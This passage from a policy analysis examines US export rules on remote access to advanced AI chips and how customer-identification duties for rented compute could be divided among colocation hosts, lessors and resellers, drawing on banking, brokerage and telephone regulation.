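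The case for treating the Singaporean lessor as the applicant is the strongest. It owns the chips and operates the data centre, and the word "indirect" covers the reseller's customer. Its best defence would be that it did not know about the developer. Morrison Foerster describes the knowledge test as applying to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips, but the preamble's sentence about later changes does not repeat that test. To use this defence, the lessor would also have to show that it had not avoided finding out, which would be difficult if it had leased 1,000 chips to a reseller without asking where the reseller's customers were based.

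The reseller is the hardest case. It chose the end user, so it arguably made the transfer, but it never held a chip, and under the 2009 opinion selling remote access is not an export. If that reasoning still covers sales by companies without hardware, the reseller has transferred nothing and the lessor must apply. If a change of end user is enough by itself to count as a transfer, the reseller is an "other party making the transfer" and may need to apply too.

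The preamble's phrase does not limit the duty to one company. This could make enforcement easier, since the bureau could pursue whichever company it was able to reach, but the lessor and the reseller might each assume that the other had applied. Whichever one applies will need information from the other, because the lessor knows how many chips are in use and the reseller knows who is using them.

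### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that people see on shopping sites and social media. The bureau exempted them because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters commercially because large Chinese internet companies run such systems for customers around the world.

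A lessor will find it difficult to verify that a customer qualifies for this exception. The same chips can train a recommender system and a language model, and a customer who wants the exception has a reason to disguise one kind of work as the other. Most lessors will therefore have to start from the customer's declaration.

A customer can also change how it uses the chips during the rental. A social media company might rent 2,000 H100s for recommendations and six months later move half of them to training a language model. The new use would require a licence, but the lessor's order book would still show 2,000 chips rented to the same customer. Use is therefore harder for the lessor to check than the location of a customer's headquarters, which it can find in company records.

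### Services that began before the rule

A data centre that was already supplying a covered customer above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. An operator that has only applied by then would miss the deadline.

The preamble warns of an unusual penalty for missing it, saying that such a data centre must obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threatens its supply of new chips, which is serious for a lessor that has to replace its hardware every few years. It is less clear whether continuing the old service would itself be a violation. The bureau may have chosen this wording because no new transfer occurs when a customer keeps using the same machines.

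Earlier guidance complicates these operators' position. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, clarified that companies needed a licence to export advanced chips to any entity whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the entity itself was located. The requirement dated from November 2023. Exporters had become unsure of it because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, moved it to another section in January 2025, and the Trump administration then announced that it would not enforce the scheme.

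The guidance included a reassurance that, "until further notice", it did not require "bona fide" data centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips. The November rule appears to be that notice for operators with large covered customers, but the reassurance presumably still helps those below the threshold.

Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to analyse the ultimate beneficial ownership of end users in response to the May guidance. That advice was about companies receiving chips. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence to import 1,000 H100s, but according to Wiley, export controls before November did not bar a data centre from renting the same number to it.

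The law firm Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. One likely source of dispute is the word "for" in the preamble, which describes a licence as already necessary for exports of chips "for" companies based in the listed countries. If a lessor bought a cluster to serve a single Chinese tenant, the government might argue that the chips were for that tenant from the start. The lessor could reply that it bought the chips for its own business and that renting them out was not an export. The outcome affects whether lessors face penalties for contracts they signed before November.

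### User lists in the January rule

Commerce had already tried a different way of controlling remote users in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on some chip exports to China. Exporters could now seek case-by-case approval, rather than expect refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* (2026) gives the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples. The bureau expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

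The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the ultimate consignee, the company that receives the chips, to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States.

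The applicant must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of remote end users that are based in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. PolicyRisk describes these as the intended users of rented infrastructure. The 758-chip minimum does not apply to this list, so it must include small users too.

The two rules require due diligence at different points in the chain. Under the January rule, an exporter has to obtain the names of the end users before shipping, even though it may never deal with them. Because the rule says "end users", naming a reseller should not be enough, and the consignee would have to obtain the names of the reseller's customers. Section 744.24 lets a data centre take on new customers after delivery, but requires a licence if they fall into the covered group and use enough computing power.

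An advance list gives officials a chance to refuse a user before the chips arrive. Even an honest list can easily become outdated, since a neocloud may keep a chip for years and gain new customers every month. The consignee's identity checks are supposed to cover those later customers. The November rule deals with them more directly, though officials may not learn of a new customer unless somebody applies for a licence or reports the failure to apply.

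### Pressure on foreign companies and governments

The United States cannot readily inspect a data centre in another country, but the centre's operator will probably want more American chips. The November rule uses this dependence to deter evasion. Its preamble warns that foreign companies that evade the rule could face temporary export prohibitions or be added to the Entity List, which names parties that need special permission to receive US goods. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export licensing.

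The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, subject to reports that Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly. An American neocloud in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. Both must still comply with § 744.24 if they serve covered customers.

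Officials can use licences to set conditions that the general rule leaves out. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reported that the administration was already imposing customer checks on data-centre projects through individual licences and agreements with other governments. The administration had announced that licences for certain Middle Eastern countries would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". A non-American lessor in one of the five countries might therefore face more detailed duties than those in § 744.24, and the duties could vary by licence.

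Early reactions concerned how the government made the rule as well as what it requires. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication, The Next Web, that they knew of no earlier bureau rule written outside the bureau. The Treasury also oversees the rules on correspondent bank accounts, but the preamble assigns responsibility using the export-control concept of a transfer.

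Morrison Foerster singled out the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres for industry comment. It also advised operators and cloud companies to review their contracts and customer checks at once, because the rule is already in force. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, about a month before the deadline for existing services.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would give Commerce broader authority. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let the bureau regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items covered by the export regulations.

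Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explained that the bill then needed Senate approval and the President's signature, and that two Republicans and two Democrats had backed a companion bill in the Senate. The bill had evidently not become law by mid-November, when Wiley wrote that the export rules had not barred remote access until the new regulation. The November rule controls the movement and use of chips under existing law, so it does not depend on the bill.

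The bill would matter most to resellers that own no hardware and to data centres inside the United States. Those resellers could less easily argue that selling access falls outside export control, because the bureau would have power over access itself. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so an American lessor that rents 1,000 H100s in Texas to a Chinese company appears to need no licence under it. The bill would allow the bureau to restrict a foreign company's remote use of those chips, which are subject to the export regulations even while they remain in Texas.

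## Choosing which company answers for the end user

The two US approaches hold different companies responsible for a reseller's customers. The 2024 draft made American suppliers police their foreign resellers, while the export rule of November 2026 applies to companies that transfer chips knowing who will use them. Under both, it becomes unclear who is responsible when one reseller supplies another, and a developer with something to hide has a strong reason to rent through such a chain.

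Suppose a lessor rents 20,000 H100s for six months to a reseller. The reseller rents all of them to a second reseller, which rents them to a developer that signed up through a front company. The developer completes a training run of slightly more than 10^26 operations without an AI licence, in a country that requires one. At $2 per chip-hour, six months' rent for the chips costs about $173 million. The developer has broken the law, but it may have vanished by the time anyone finds out, so the government also wants to hold one of the suppliers responsible.

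### What makes a company the right one to hold responsible

The choice depends first on who has the information. The lessor knows that 20,000 linked chips ran for six months, and the second reseller has the front company's papers. A law can oblige the second reseller to hand over those papers. Giving a reseller the lessor's view of the network is harder, because the reseller would need staff who could interpret it.

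The company that controls the machines has the power to stop a run, but it need not be the one that detects the violation. Heim and colleagues recommend keeping verification separate from enforcement, because a provider may have to cut off a customer based on evidence from the police.

The choice also depends on cost. Economists who study law call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider", and often argue that the law should make that party liable. That party may be the lessor, even though the second reseller already collects the customer's signature and payment, because tracing the owners of a foreign front company takes specialists. If a small team of them costs $500,000 a year, a lessor with 50 large customers pays $10,000 per customer, while a reseller with two pays $250,000.

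A penalty deters only a company that can pay it. If the second reseller keeps 10% of the price, it earns about $17 million from the contract. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $69 million to make the deal unprofitable on average. But if the reseller has only $3 million in assets, and its owners have already taken out the profit, it can lose no more than $3 million, so its expected loss is $750,000. Even a company that small could handle the contract if the developer paid in advance.

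Finally, the regulator has to be able to reach the company. A lessor has servers that officials can find, whereas a reseller might be a three-person company in a country that does not cooperate. The number of companies also matters. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 providers and rated 84 for *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, an industry rating of GPU clouds that they state covers 95% of the market by volume. If the 84 rated companies make up that 95%, a regulator could cover most of the market by dealing with them alone.

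The lessor is the strongest candidate on most of these points, but it does not have the developer's name. A government could deal with that problem in at least four ways, and each would treat the example differently.

| Division of the duty | What the law would require | Who has broken it in the example, besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the machines answers for everyone downstream | The lessor makes sure that every large user is entitled to the chips | The lessor |
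| Each supplier checks its direct customer | A supplier identifies its customer and, if the customer resells, tests the customer's own checks | Any company whose check fell short, or possibly none |
| The company that sells to the end user identifies it | The last seller keeps the file, and companies upstream may demand it | The second reseller, if it accepted poor evidence |
| Every company answers for what it knew or should have known | Each company acts on warning signs | Whichever company ignored one |

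### Making the company that runs the machines answer for everyone

Egan and Heim come closest to this position. They would place the duty on compute providers, and their list of possible requirements includes "investigating details of sublessors" where relevant. They note that Microsoft had also called for customer checks on advanced AI computing. Heim and colleagues also give the provider the main role, but do not work out what happens when a provider sells through others. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a more recent proposal, includes know-your-customer requirements in a wider plan for a cloud market it describes as dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

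The main advantage of this approach is that the lessor would remain responsible even if the developer added a third and a fourth reseller. The lessor would also have a reason to limit how far its customers resell, even without a rule on resale.

Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light because, they argued, most customers use either far less computation than a high threshold or far more, so a provider would have few borderline cases to study. They suggested warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold for customers whose total is uncertain at the start. In the example, those warnings would come after about 86 and 138 days. The first would leave the lessor almost three months to find out who the user was, and the second would leave about five weeks.

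The main objection to making the lessor answer for the developer is that the two have no contract. The lessor would need the resellers' customer lists, which resellers guard closely, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out. Holding the lessor liable whatever precautions it took may also be unfair, because it would pay the penalty even when a skilled forger had deceived everyone.

A high threshold largely answers the first complaint. The lessor in the example needs only the name of the user of 20,000 chips, and an independent custodian could hold even that. Pricing can partly address the second complaint, because a lessor that expects to pay for its resellers' mistakes can demand a deposit from them or charge them more. Large resellers could probably afford this, but a lessor might refuse to deal with new ones.

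The lessor's interest in the contract is harder to overcome. Heim and colleagues suggested that governments might license compute providers, as they license the operators of other critical infrastructure, and inspect them without warning, which would be a serious undertaking. In 2023, Egan and Heim could argue that the duty would fall mainly on well-resourced companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. The market that Nanos and colleagues surveyed two years later has many more sellers, some with much less money to spend on compliance.

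### Having each supplier check the next company

The lessor would check the first reseller and test how that reseller checks its own customers. The first reseller would do the same with the second, and the second would identify the developer. Banks work this way with their respondent banks, and the 2024 draft would have applied a version of this approach to foreign resellers.

US telephone companies have a similar duty. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires each company to take reasonable and effective steps to ensure that the companies that pass it calls do not send it a high volume of illegal ones. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) calls this "know your upstream provider", where "upstream" means towards the caller. The company that serves the caller has a separate duty to know its customers.

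Every check in this arrangement is between parties that already have a contract, which makes it easier to carry out. A supplier can ask its customer for documents, visit its office and stop serving it if the answers are poor. No reseller has to give its whole customer list to a competitor.

But the protection weakens with distance. Suppose that a supplier picks a careful reseller nine times out of ten, and that a careful reseller identifies its customer correctly nine times out of ten. In the example, the lessor and the first reseller must both choose well and the second reseller must then identify the developer:

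0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

With two more resellers in the chain, the figure falls to 59%. A developer with something to hide will also look for a careless company instead of choosing at random. In comments on the telephone rules, Transaction Network Services told the FCC that bad actors exploit the entry points "with the weakest protections".

The rules for US stockbrokers offer a partial answer. One broker often deals with the customer while another, the carrying firm, holds the customer's money and securities. FINRA's *4311. Carrying Agreements*, a rule from the industry's self-regulator, requires the two firms to divide their work in writing. Where the carrying firm knows the individual customers, the agreement must assign nine functions, including opening accounts, keeping records and monitoring activity. FINRA must approve the agreement before it takes effect, although firms can reuse an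 approved form with other US brokers. The carrying firm must always safeguard the customers' money and securities, whatever the agreement says. Each firm must also give the other any data it holds that the other needs to perform its assigned functions. When a broker obtains these services on behalf of other brokers, it must name them to the carrying firm, and the agreement must "identify and bind every direct and indirect recipient".

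Under that last requirement, the lessor would have known the second reseller's name and had a contract with it, so it could have asked directly who was using the 20,000 chips. The data-sharing clause would suit rented compute equally well, since the lessor has the usage records and the reseller has the customer file. Cloud companies are used to dividing work in writing. Heim and colleagues describe how providers usually secure the building, hardware and network, while customers secure the software and data they control.

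FINRA supervises its member brokers and can reject a bad agreement, but no one does this for a lessor and a reseller. The stronger company could therefore write a contract that gives the weaker one all the duties and no means of performing them. Evidence that the rule works is limited even in broking. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-26* described clear allocation of responsibilities as the historical purpose of the rules it replaced, and FINRA has since asked for views on whether the current rule achieves that purpose.

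### Leaving identification to the company that sells to the end user

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's account of who holds customers' details supports part of this arrangement, though the coalition did not propose it. It makes sense for the reseller to identify customers if it already has their details. The developer's papers would stay with the second reseller until the lessor or the first reseller had grounds to demand them.

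This arrangement has the least duplication of the four and is probably the best for privacy. Each customer goes through one identity check, run by a company that can withhold the login until the customer passes.

The weakness of making the last seller answer for the end user is that this seller may be the smallest and poorest company in the chain. A developer could even set up its own reseller, write the customer file about itself, and give the lessor orderly records on request.

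A public register could make it harder to use a disposable reseller. US telephone companies may accept calls directly only from companies listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in 2021. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), resellers must file too, and the register holds more than 11,000 filings. Each filer describes its measures against illegal calls, including how it checks its customers. If the FCC removes a filing, every other company must stop taking calls directly from that filer, so the sanction works even on a company that could never pay a fine. But the FCC is now exploring whether bad actors create dummy filings for companies that do not really operate, so that a removed company can quickly resume business under another name. It has also asked whether filers should provide a letter of credit, which is a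 bank's promise to pay. This would help the FCC collect penalties, and a company returning under a new name would have to persuade a bank to back it again.

The register also began with a gap in the middle of the chain. The trade association USTelecom warned that the original text might require a listing only from the company where a call began, and not from companies that passed it along, according to TransNexus' *Is there a flaw in the Robocall Mitigation Database rule?* Congress had defined "voice service" in a way that excluded these intermediate companies, and the FCC's register rules used the same definition (Federal Register, 2023). The FCC later extended the filing duty to them, and since May 2024 other companies have had to refuse calls from any that are not listed. A register for compute would have the same gap if it covered only companies that sell to end users, because the first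 reseller in the example does not sell to them.

A compute register should be easier to run than the telephone register because it would be much smaller. Even with five times the 209 sellers that Nanos and colleagues tracked, it would be less than a tenth of the size. Officials could examine each application before accepting it. The FCC has only now proposed that a filing should not count until its staff accept and publish it.

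Under the telephone rules, a company that authenticates a call attaches a grade of A, B or C to show how much it knows about its direct customer and that customer's right to use the number. A reseller could similarly tell the lessor whether it had verified a user's owners or only recorded a name. If a dishonest reseller gave every customer an A, it would be making a specific false statement, which is easier to punish than a vague failure to be careful.

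The law would still have to define "reseller". The coalition wanted the term to cover only services bought for resale with the supplier's express authorisation. That would sensibly protect companies that build applications on rented servers, but it would leave out anyone who resells chips secretly. Egan and Heim suggested that, depending on the threat, officials might search the dark web for undisclosed resale of large amounts of computing power. If the law made resale without permission an offence, officials could enforce it against any such resale they found.

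### Holding every company to what it should have known

The export rule of November 2026 depends on what a company knew or deliberately ignored. A government could make that the general principle, so that each company in the chain would answer for what it knew and for what a reasonable company in its position would have found out.

This approach matches responsibility to what each company can see. The host in the example supplies about 28 megawatts and cannot learn anything about licences from that, so it would normally not be held responsible. The lessor might be, if the first reseller had said that it served small businesses and then used 20,000 linked chips for what looked like a single job. The approach also covers business arrangements that the drafters did not foresee. For example, an online marketplace or a leasing company could not avoid responsibility by showing that it fell outside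 the definition of a reseller.

The coalition objected to a similar standard in the 2024 draft because it thought providers could not see enough of what their customers run. It also complained that the draft set no clear standard for customer checks, and said the threat of large penalties would push providers to make those checks too burdensome. A company with little to lose might instead do few checks and wait for a regulator to prove that it should have known more.

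The FCC's experience suggests that this second danger is real. It let telephone companies choose their own "reasonable steps" against illegal calls because their circumstances vary. Its staff now frequently find plans with very little information and worry that the companies behind them have no adequate programme. In May 2026 the FCC proposed minimum measures for dealing with other telephone companies. A company would have to collect and verify specified information, review the other company's compliance, monitor its traffic and refuse it service if it was a likely source of illegal calls.

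A government could keep the broad principle and still tell companies what to look for. Egan and Heim's examples of high-risk signs include funding from an unclear source, large flows of data to or from a country of concern, and a request for much more computing power than current leading models need. A company that properly investigated a published sign would be safe from penalties, and one that did nothing would have no excuse. This would address most of the coalition's complaint about uncertainty, though evaders would also learn which signs to avoid.

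Even with such a list, the principle works poorly on its own. It requires no particular company to obtain the developer's name, and after a violation the lessor and both resellers could each argue that the warning signs were clearer to someone else. It would work better as a backstop to one of the other arrangements, covering companies that carried out their assigned checks and then ignored what they found.

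### What a second and third check add

A cautious legislator might give the same duty to everyone. If the lessor and both resellers each had to identify the developer, the chance that all three would miss it seems small. Suppose each check catches half of bad customers, and the three succeed or fail independently. An eighth of bad customers would then pass all three:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5% caught

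The second check raises the share caught from 50% to 75%, and the third raises it to 87.5%. But these gains depend on each company doing its own check. If the lessor and the first reseller accept the second reseller's file, the three companies together catch only 50%, and the government has paid for two compliance programmes that add nothing.

Reliance on others can also make each company less careful. If all three assume that someone else will find the problem, and each now catches only 20% of bad customers, together they catch 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 49%, slightly fewer than one company would catch by doing the job properly.

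Several companies can check a customer carefully and all miss the same fraud. Three compliance officers may examine the same forged certificate of incorporation, and if it fools the first, it will probably fool the others. Repeated checks also turn away more honest customers. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of them, three independent checks reject nearly 6%.

The arithmetic is better when companies use different evidence. Suppose the second reseller's identity check still catches half of bad customers. The lessor does not repeat it, but compares the customer's declared purpose with its use of the chips, which on its own would catch 30%. If the host's power records would expose another 10% by revealing machines that the lessor had not declared, and the three methods fail independently, together they catch:

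1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 68.5%

These rates are illustrative, but the comparison does not depend on their exact values. Two fairly weak checks on new evidence catch more than reading the same file two more times. A front company with perfect papers could still reveal itself by how it used the chips.

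## Writing the duties of hosts, lessors and resellers

A rule could combine parts of these arrangements. The company that sells to the end user would verify who that user is. The lessor would test its resellers' checks and learn the name of every large user, and the host would keep records of its tenants and their power. No country has adopted this division as of December 2026. Some of the duties already exist in export law or ordinary contracts, and the rest are proposals.

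Existing law covers only part of the chain. The United States has no general rule requiring lessors to identify their customers, because a rule drafted in 2024 never took effect. The 2026 export rules require customer checks, but only for certain chips abroad. According to PolicyRisk, the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also requires exporters to verify the recipient's physical security and its limits on moving model weights.

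*Data Center Security* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale for developers of US data centres, already recommends checking the identity and intended use of tenants as well as cloud customers. This is advice on managing export-control risk, not a legal duty on every host.

### Resale terms in today's contracts

Suppliers at every layer already restrict resale. Equinix, a large colocation company, bars its US federal customers from sublicensing their space without its "express prior written consent". CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI bars OpenAI from renting out or reselling any part of the service "unless mutually agreed". CoreWeave's stricter terms for trial services forbid giving any third party access. Under TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024), every buyer on that GPU marketplace declares that the purchase is "not for resale or use by another entity".

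The *Terms of Service* (2025) of San Francisco Compute, another GPU marketplace, let a customer with prior authorisation resell unused time on the marketplace itself, where the new buyer also needs an account. A rule should allow channels like this, because a total ban would probably push customers to resell unused time secretly.

These terms let suppliers refuse a resale but don't require them to check for resales. Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) says the company is "not obligated to monitor" the information that passes through its services. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) reserves the right to investigate misuse but says the company "has no obligation" to do so. San Francisco Compute gives "no warranty as to the identity, character or conduct of customers". Much of a drafter's work is therefore turning rights that suppliers already hold into duties.

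Since November 2026, lessors abroad have had to ask where a customer's parent has its headquarters, but customers' promises about sanctions also leave this out. Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), a customer promises that it is not in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or Crimea. San Francisco Compute's list adds Belarus, Russia and Venezuela, and covers a customer's owners too. Neither list includes China, so a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent could truthfully make either promise unless it appeared on a US list of restricted parties. Both sets of terms also require customers to obey the law in general, but a lessor cannot learn from that where the parent has its headquarters.

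### Colocation hosts

| When | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | Identify the tenant, its beneficial owners and the owner of the hardware | Proposal; lawyers advise tenant checks |
| Before the contract | Require notice of any subletting | Contracts go further and require consent |
| During it | Record contracted and drawn power every month | Proposal; hosts need much of this for billing |
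| When something looks wrong | Disconnect a tenant on a lawful order | Contracts allow it; a specific duty is a proposal |
| At its end | Report any AI chips left behind and check whoever buys them | Proposal; export law covers sales abroad |

The tenant on the lease may not be the company that runs the machines, because companies resell colocation space too. Verizon, for example, offers customers a cabinet or private cage with power in Equinix's buildings (*Colocation*, 2019). Equinix also accepts payment from a reseller or other "billing partner" on a tenant's behalf. A rule should treat anyone who sublets space as the host of that space, and require each host to record the tenant, the payer and the hardware owner separately. The tenant could establish who owns the hardware by showing the purchase invoice or equipment lease when the servers arrive.

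A host that has failed to identify the real operator may find the mistake in its own records. Equinix requires each tenant to keep a current list of the people who may enter its space. If every technician on the list works for a company that the lease does not mention, the host should ask who runs the machines. Similarly, two small tenants with many cables (which Equinix calls "cross connects") between their cages may be running one large cluster.

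Contracted power alone would not reveal that a tenant is filling its hall slowly or never fills it. Monthly average and peak power draw are enough to catch large discrepancies between the chips a tenant declares and the power it uses. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a tenant that declares 1,000 H100s should draw about 1.4 megawatts, and a reading of 2.8 megawatts would need an explanation.

Hosts should not have to inspect workloads. They see only power use and, at most, traffic volume, so inspection would require access to their tenants' machines. A host's staff would then hold administrator rights over servers belonging to several rival AI companies, and a thief who stole the staff's passwords could copy all of those companies' models. Customers limit such access even for their direct suppliers. For example, CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI bars CoreWeave from looking at OpenAI's data except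 where the law requires it. An inspection duty could also mislead officials, who might read a host's silence as approval when the host had found only encrypted files and had nothing to report.

Equinix already reserves the right to suspend a customer that breaks its acceptable-use policy and to disclose that customer's identity to the authorities. A duty to disconnect should apply only when a court or regulator orders it. The order should go to the operator first, and to the host only if the operator refuses or cannot be trusted with a warning. The order also has to specify which racks to disconnect. If it names only an end user, the host will have to send it back or cut off the whole tenant. Either response would show that officials had not obtained the lessor's records first.

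If a federal customer does not remove its equipment or say what to do with it within ten days of a colocation contract's end, Equinix may treat the equipment as abandoned and sell it. A host that applied this term to a failed neocloud could end up selling thousands of controlled chips. The host should notify the regulator before any sale and record the serial numbers and the buyer.

### Lessors

| When | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
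|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | Identify the customer and its beneficial owners | Contracts rely on the customer's promises; export law requires checks for some chips abroad |
| Before the contract | Ask whether the customer will resell, and test a reseller's own checks | Contracts restrict resale; the test is a proposal |
| Before access | Obtain the name of every end user above a size limit | Proposal; lessors abroad need it in practice to comply with the November rule |
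| During it | Log which chips went to whom, and when | Proposal; lessors need much of this for billing |
| When something looks wrong | Suspend the suspect servers | Standard terms allow it; at least one very large contract restricts it |
| At its end | Keep the identity file and chip log for two years | Proposal, with the period taken from the 2024 draft |

A lessor that asks customers whether they resell needs to define "resell", since almost every AI company sells something that runs on rented chips. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI makes a sensible distinction by letting OpenAI use the servers to provide services to its own customers but not rent out the servers themselves. The agreement also lets any company in which OpenAI holds more than half the votes place orders under the same terms. The lessor should record which affiliate placed each order, because otherwise the end user can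 change within a corporate group without anyone updating the file.

To test a reseller's checks, the lessor or an independent auditor could read a random sample of its customer files. If one file in ten is defective, a sample of 20 will include at least one defective file 88% of the time:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If only one file in fifty is defective, the chance of finding one falls to 33%. The auditor should therefore read the files of all the largest users and sample the rest. The auditor could also try to buy capacity in the name of a company that does not exist. If a reseller has not refused or questioned any applicant in a year, its customers may be very good, or its check may be ineffective.

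The limit above which a reseller must give the lessor a user's name could be 12 million TPP, the same as in the November export rule. That is 758 H100s, far too few for a large training run, so a lessor could safely leave smaller users' names with the reseller. The limit must apply to each end user's total across all the lessor's resellers, using the customer numbers described earlier. Otherwise, users will split their orders into reservations just below the limit, such as 700 or 750 chips.

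The log should record each server's serial number, the customer number attached to it, and when each assignment began and ended. A 20,000-chip cluster has 2,500 eight-chip servers, so the file stays manageable even if assignments change often. Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave may compile statistics about the service only on matters such as uptime, error rates and capacity use, and those statistics must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information. A law that required CoreWeave to classify workloads would have to override this term expressly, but a lessor can compile a log of assignments from its own inventory and order book.

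The log also has to stay current. The AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2025), since abandoned, required companies that supplied chips under an exception for manufacturers to count the chips entering and leaving each facility and update their records at least every six months. That interval might suit a warehouse, but it is too long for a lessor, which can reassign its servers many times in six months.

A rule would change existing contracts most in their suspension terms. CoreWeave's general policy allows it to suspend a customer when it decides in good faith that the customer has broken the rules. OpenAI negotiated much stronger protection. Its agreement with CoreWeave permits suspension to comply with a court or law-enforcement order, or with a legally binding demand from an agency that oversees CoreWeave. The suspension clause also covers planned maintenance and events outside the parties' control,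 and refers to the payment section for further grounds. It does not list CoreWeave's own suspicion as a ground, even though OpenAI is the kind of customer that trains the largest models.

A law could deal with this in two ways. It could create an agency to oversee lessors and let it issue binding demands at short notice, which would fit the agreement as it stands. Or it could require lessors to act on their own suspicion, which would mean overriding contracts like this one and protecting lessors from claims for damages. The first way is better for large customers, since a mistaken suspension is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 20,000 chips costs $960,000 a day in rent. Under CoreWeave's agreement, OpenAI stops paying during a suspension unless its own breach was the sole cause, so CoreWeave would bear the loss if a regulator suspected the wrong customer. This gives a lessor a strong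 reason to delay. A delay would appear in its records as a long gap between its first internal alert and its first question to the customer.

After the contract ends, the lessor doesn't need to keep what the customer stored on its machines. CoreWeave's standard terms commit it to deleting customers' data within 180 days of being told to, after a recovery period of up to 30 days. The terms define this data as what customers upload or create, which should not include the lessor's own assignment log. A rule should explicitly exempt the log, or a customer could claim that its deletion request covers this evidence too.

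### Resellers, small neoclouds and marketplaces

| When | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | Identify the end user, its beneficial owners and its purpose | Proposal; the 2024 draft covered identity and owners |
| Before the contract | Confirm any AI licence with the authority that issued it | Proposal; no international AI licence exists |
| Before the contract | Obtain the supplier's consent before selling to another reseller | Contract |
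| During it | Attach a customer number to each reservation, and repeat the checks after a change of owner or a large increase in use | Proposal |
| When something looks wrong | Answer the supplier's questions and suspend the user's login | Suspension is in contracts; fixed deadlines are a proposal |
| At its end | Leave a copy of the customer file with a custodian | Proposal |

A small neocloud that owns its chips has both the reseller's duty to identify end users and the lessor's duty to log chips.

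Providers usually collect little information from new customers. Commenters told BIS in 2021 that providers collected no uniform set of data, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. BIS left national identity numbers out of its 2024 draft because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. That makes sense for thousands of small accounts, but a reseller can reasonably ask a customer above the size limit for a company registration number and the main owners' passports.

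The ownership threshold affects which owners appear in the file. If five people each own 20% of a front company, none reaches the draft's 25% threshold, although the draft would still cover anyone with substantial control. All five would appear under the 10% threshold that US banks use for some foreign respondents. Identical shareholdings just under the threshold are a sign that someone structured the company to avoid it. The draft would also apply the checks to any beneficial owner who joined an account later, which matters for rentals that last for years.

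A reseller should check a customer's AI licence with the authority that issued it, asking whether the licence is genuine, who holds it and how much of it remains unused. For example, a developer licensed to train with up to 10^26 operations might ask to rent 20,000 H100s for nine months. On the earlier assumptions, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is more than the licence allows. The authority could then subtract each rental from the licensed amount. Otherwise, a developer could use the same valid licence with four resellers, even if each of them checked that it was genuine.

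A ban on resale that depends on a buyer's declaration is easy to break. TensorDock's buyers make the declaration by placing an offer. San Francisco Compute also prohibits customers from sharing their login details and requires each person who uses a company's account to submit an application. Under these rules, secret resale may show up as one account with logins from many unrelated companies' networks, or as a buyer whose use never matches its stated business.

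A rule also has to define which marketplaces count as resellers, because some sell compute themselves and others only introduce buyers to providers. TensorDock's customers contract with TensorDock, and the companies that supply the machines sign a separate agreement, so TensorDock is effectively a reseller. NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* describe a site that only connects organisations seeking chips with companies that have them. For deals made through that site, the company providing the chips should identify the user. The name on the invoice is a better test than what a company calls itself, because resellers would soon call themselves matching services if the rule relied on that.

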